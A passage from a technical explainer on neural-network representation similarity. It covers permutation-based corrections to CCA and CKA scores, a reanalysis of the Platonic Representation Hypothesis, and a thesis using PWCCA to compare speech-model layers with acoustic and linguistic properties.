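Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works with any similarity measure:

1. Compute the score $s$ for the real data.
2. Shuffle the examples in one table and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times.
3. Put all 201 scores in order and take the 191st lowest as the threshold $\tau$, which unrelated data would exceed at most 5% of the time.
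4. Report $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if the result is negative.

A score of 0.70 with a threshold of 0.60 becomes 0.25, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

They also correct for searching through layers. Between two models with 32 layers each, there are 1,024 pairs of layers, and the highest score will be high partly by luck. They therefore shuffle the examples repeatedly, using the same order in every layer, and search for the best pair after each shuffle. They use the best scores from these searches to set the threshold.

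Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 images with matching texts. Before the correction, CKA rose with the language model's ability, at a correlation of 0.86. After it, the correlation fell to 0.45, and they found no systematic rise in CKA with model size. SVCCA also lost its upward trend.

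One measure counts how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, and its correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks increasingly agree on which examples are close together but not on the distances between them.

On unrelated data, PWCCA scores approached their maximum once the number of dimensions reached the number of examples. SVCCA scores hardly changed as the number of dimensions grew, but Gröger and colleagues had reduced each table to a small, fixed number of directions. SVCCA's original rule, which keeps enough directions to explain 99% of the variance, would not give the same protection, because it would keep nearly all the directions of random data whose variance is equal in every direction.

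### Which objections apply to a generator

Kornblith and colleagues' proof applies to input-output CCA only when there are very few samples. A user with 96 inputs can draw 100,000 latent vectors, which is far too many for the proof to apply. With enough samples, the invariance to invertible linear transformations that Kornblith and colleagues criticised is an advantage, because the result should not depend on the units of the measurements.

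Their point about variation applies to the output measurements but not to independent inputs with equal variance. For the outputs, the squared cross-loadings already show how much of each measurement's variance a canonical pair explains.

Chance correlations can inflate the results in both uses. Input-output CCA has its own noise ceiling, which the debiased formula for CKA does not remove, but shuffling works for both. The correction for searching through layers also applies when a user runs CCA at several stages of a generator and reports the best result. Each shuffle should then repeat the whole search, or the user should check the best stage on fresh samples.

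Umar and Laio avoided CKA and SVCCA because both are designed for linear relations, while activations can lie on strongly curved surfaces. This objection applies fully to input-output CCA, which misses $z_3$ in the toy generator for the same reason. Their alternative measures whether examples that are close together in one table are also close in the other. Applied to a generator, it could show that similar latent vectors give similar outputs, but not which inputs are responsible.

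Similarity scores based on activations can also miss differences between tasks that matter for training. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can produce identical activations and still require completely different changes to a network's final layer, because their correct answers differ. One experiment tried to predict which task would best prepare a network for another, using tasks that shared the same prompts and differed only in the words that stood for the answers. Choosing by activation similarity gave the right task 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that also used the output errors was right 66.7% of the time. Input-output CCA includes the outputs, which activation similarity leaves out, but it describes the network as it is, so it can't predict the effect of further training either.

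### Comparing a layer with known properties

Some researchers compare a layer's activations with named properties. This approach falls between SVCCA and input-output CCA because the columns on one side are unlabeled neurons, while those on the other are interpretable. Wu and colleagues, for example, used ECCAR to relate text embeddings to word frequencies. The doctoral thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (Pasad, 2025) applies the approach on a larger scale, to 15 networks trained on large collections of recorded speech.

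Pasad used PWCCA to compare the layers of these networks with six kinds of property:

| Property | How Pasad turned it into numbers |
|---|---|
| Sound spectrum | 80 standard measurements of the energy at different frequencies |
| Speech sound | 39 columns of zeros and ones, one per sound |
| Word | 500 columns of zeros and ones, one per word |
| Pronunciation | 128 numbers, similar for words that sound alike |
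| Part of speech | 45 numbers showing how often a word has each grammatical role |
| Meaning | 41 numbers showing how often a word has each broad type of meaning |

In the part-of-speech table, for example, "light" has a value of 0.52 for noun and 0.41 for adjective. For each speech sound, Pasad averaged the activations over the middle third of its duration, because neighbouring sounds affect the beginning and the end.

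The comparison needs careful checking because the tables have many columns relative to their rows. The word analysis used about 7,000 recorded words and 500 columns of labels. If a layer has 768 neurons, as in the smaller networks, the noise-ceiling formula gives about 0.63 for the 5,600 words used to fit the weights. Pasad therefore fitted the weights on 80% of the data, used 10% to choose the strength of a ridge penalty, and computed the score on the remaining 10%. Pasad then repeated the procedure with different splits and samples.

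Pasad also ran networks with random weights as a baseline, since a high score in such a network would come from the architecture rather than from training. In the comparison with the sound spectrum, the early layers of the random networks showed a pattern, probably because their structure resembles a frequency filter. But their scores were only as high as the lowest scores of the trained networks.

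In the trained networks, the spectrum correlated most strongly with the last of the initial filtering layers or the first transformer layer after them. Pasad also measured representation similarity in the ordinary way, by comparing each transformer layer with the input to the first one. The similarity fell in the middle layers and rose again towards the end in networks trained to reconstruct that input, but kept falling in networks trained to produce text.

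These scores show that weighted sums can recover a property from a layer, but like the results from Billa's classifiers, they don't show that the network uses it. PWCCA also condenses all the pairs into one number, so a high score for speech sounds doesn't show which of the 39 sounds the layer separates well. The loadings on the label side could show this, since those columns have names.

If the filtering layers mainly compute something like a sound spectrum, as the result suggests, a network should work without them. Other researchers replaced these layers in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT with a much smaller component that starts from standard spectrum measurements. According to Pasad, the modified networks performed about as well as the originals.
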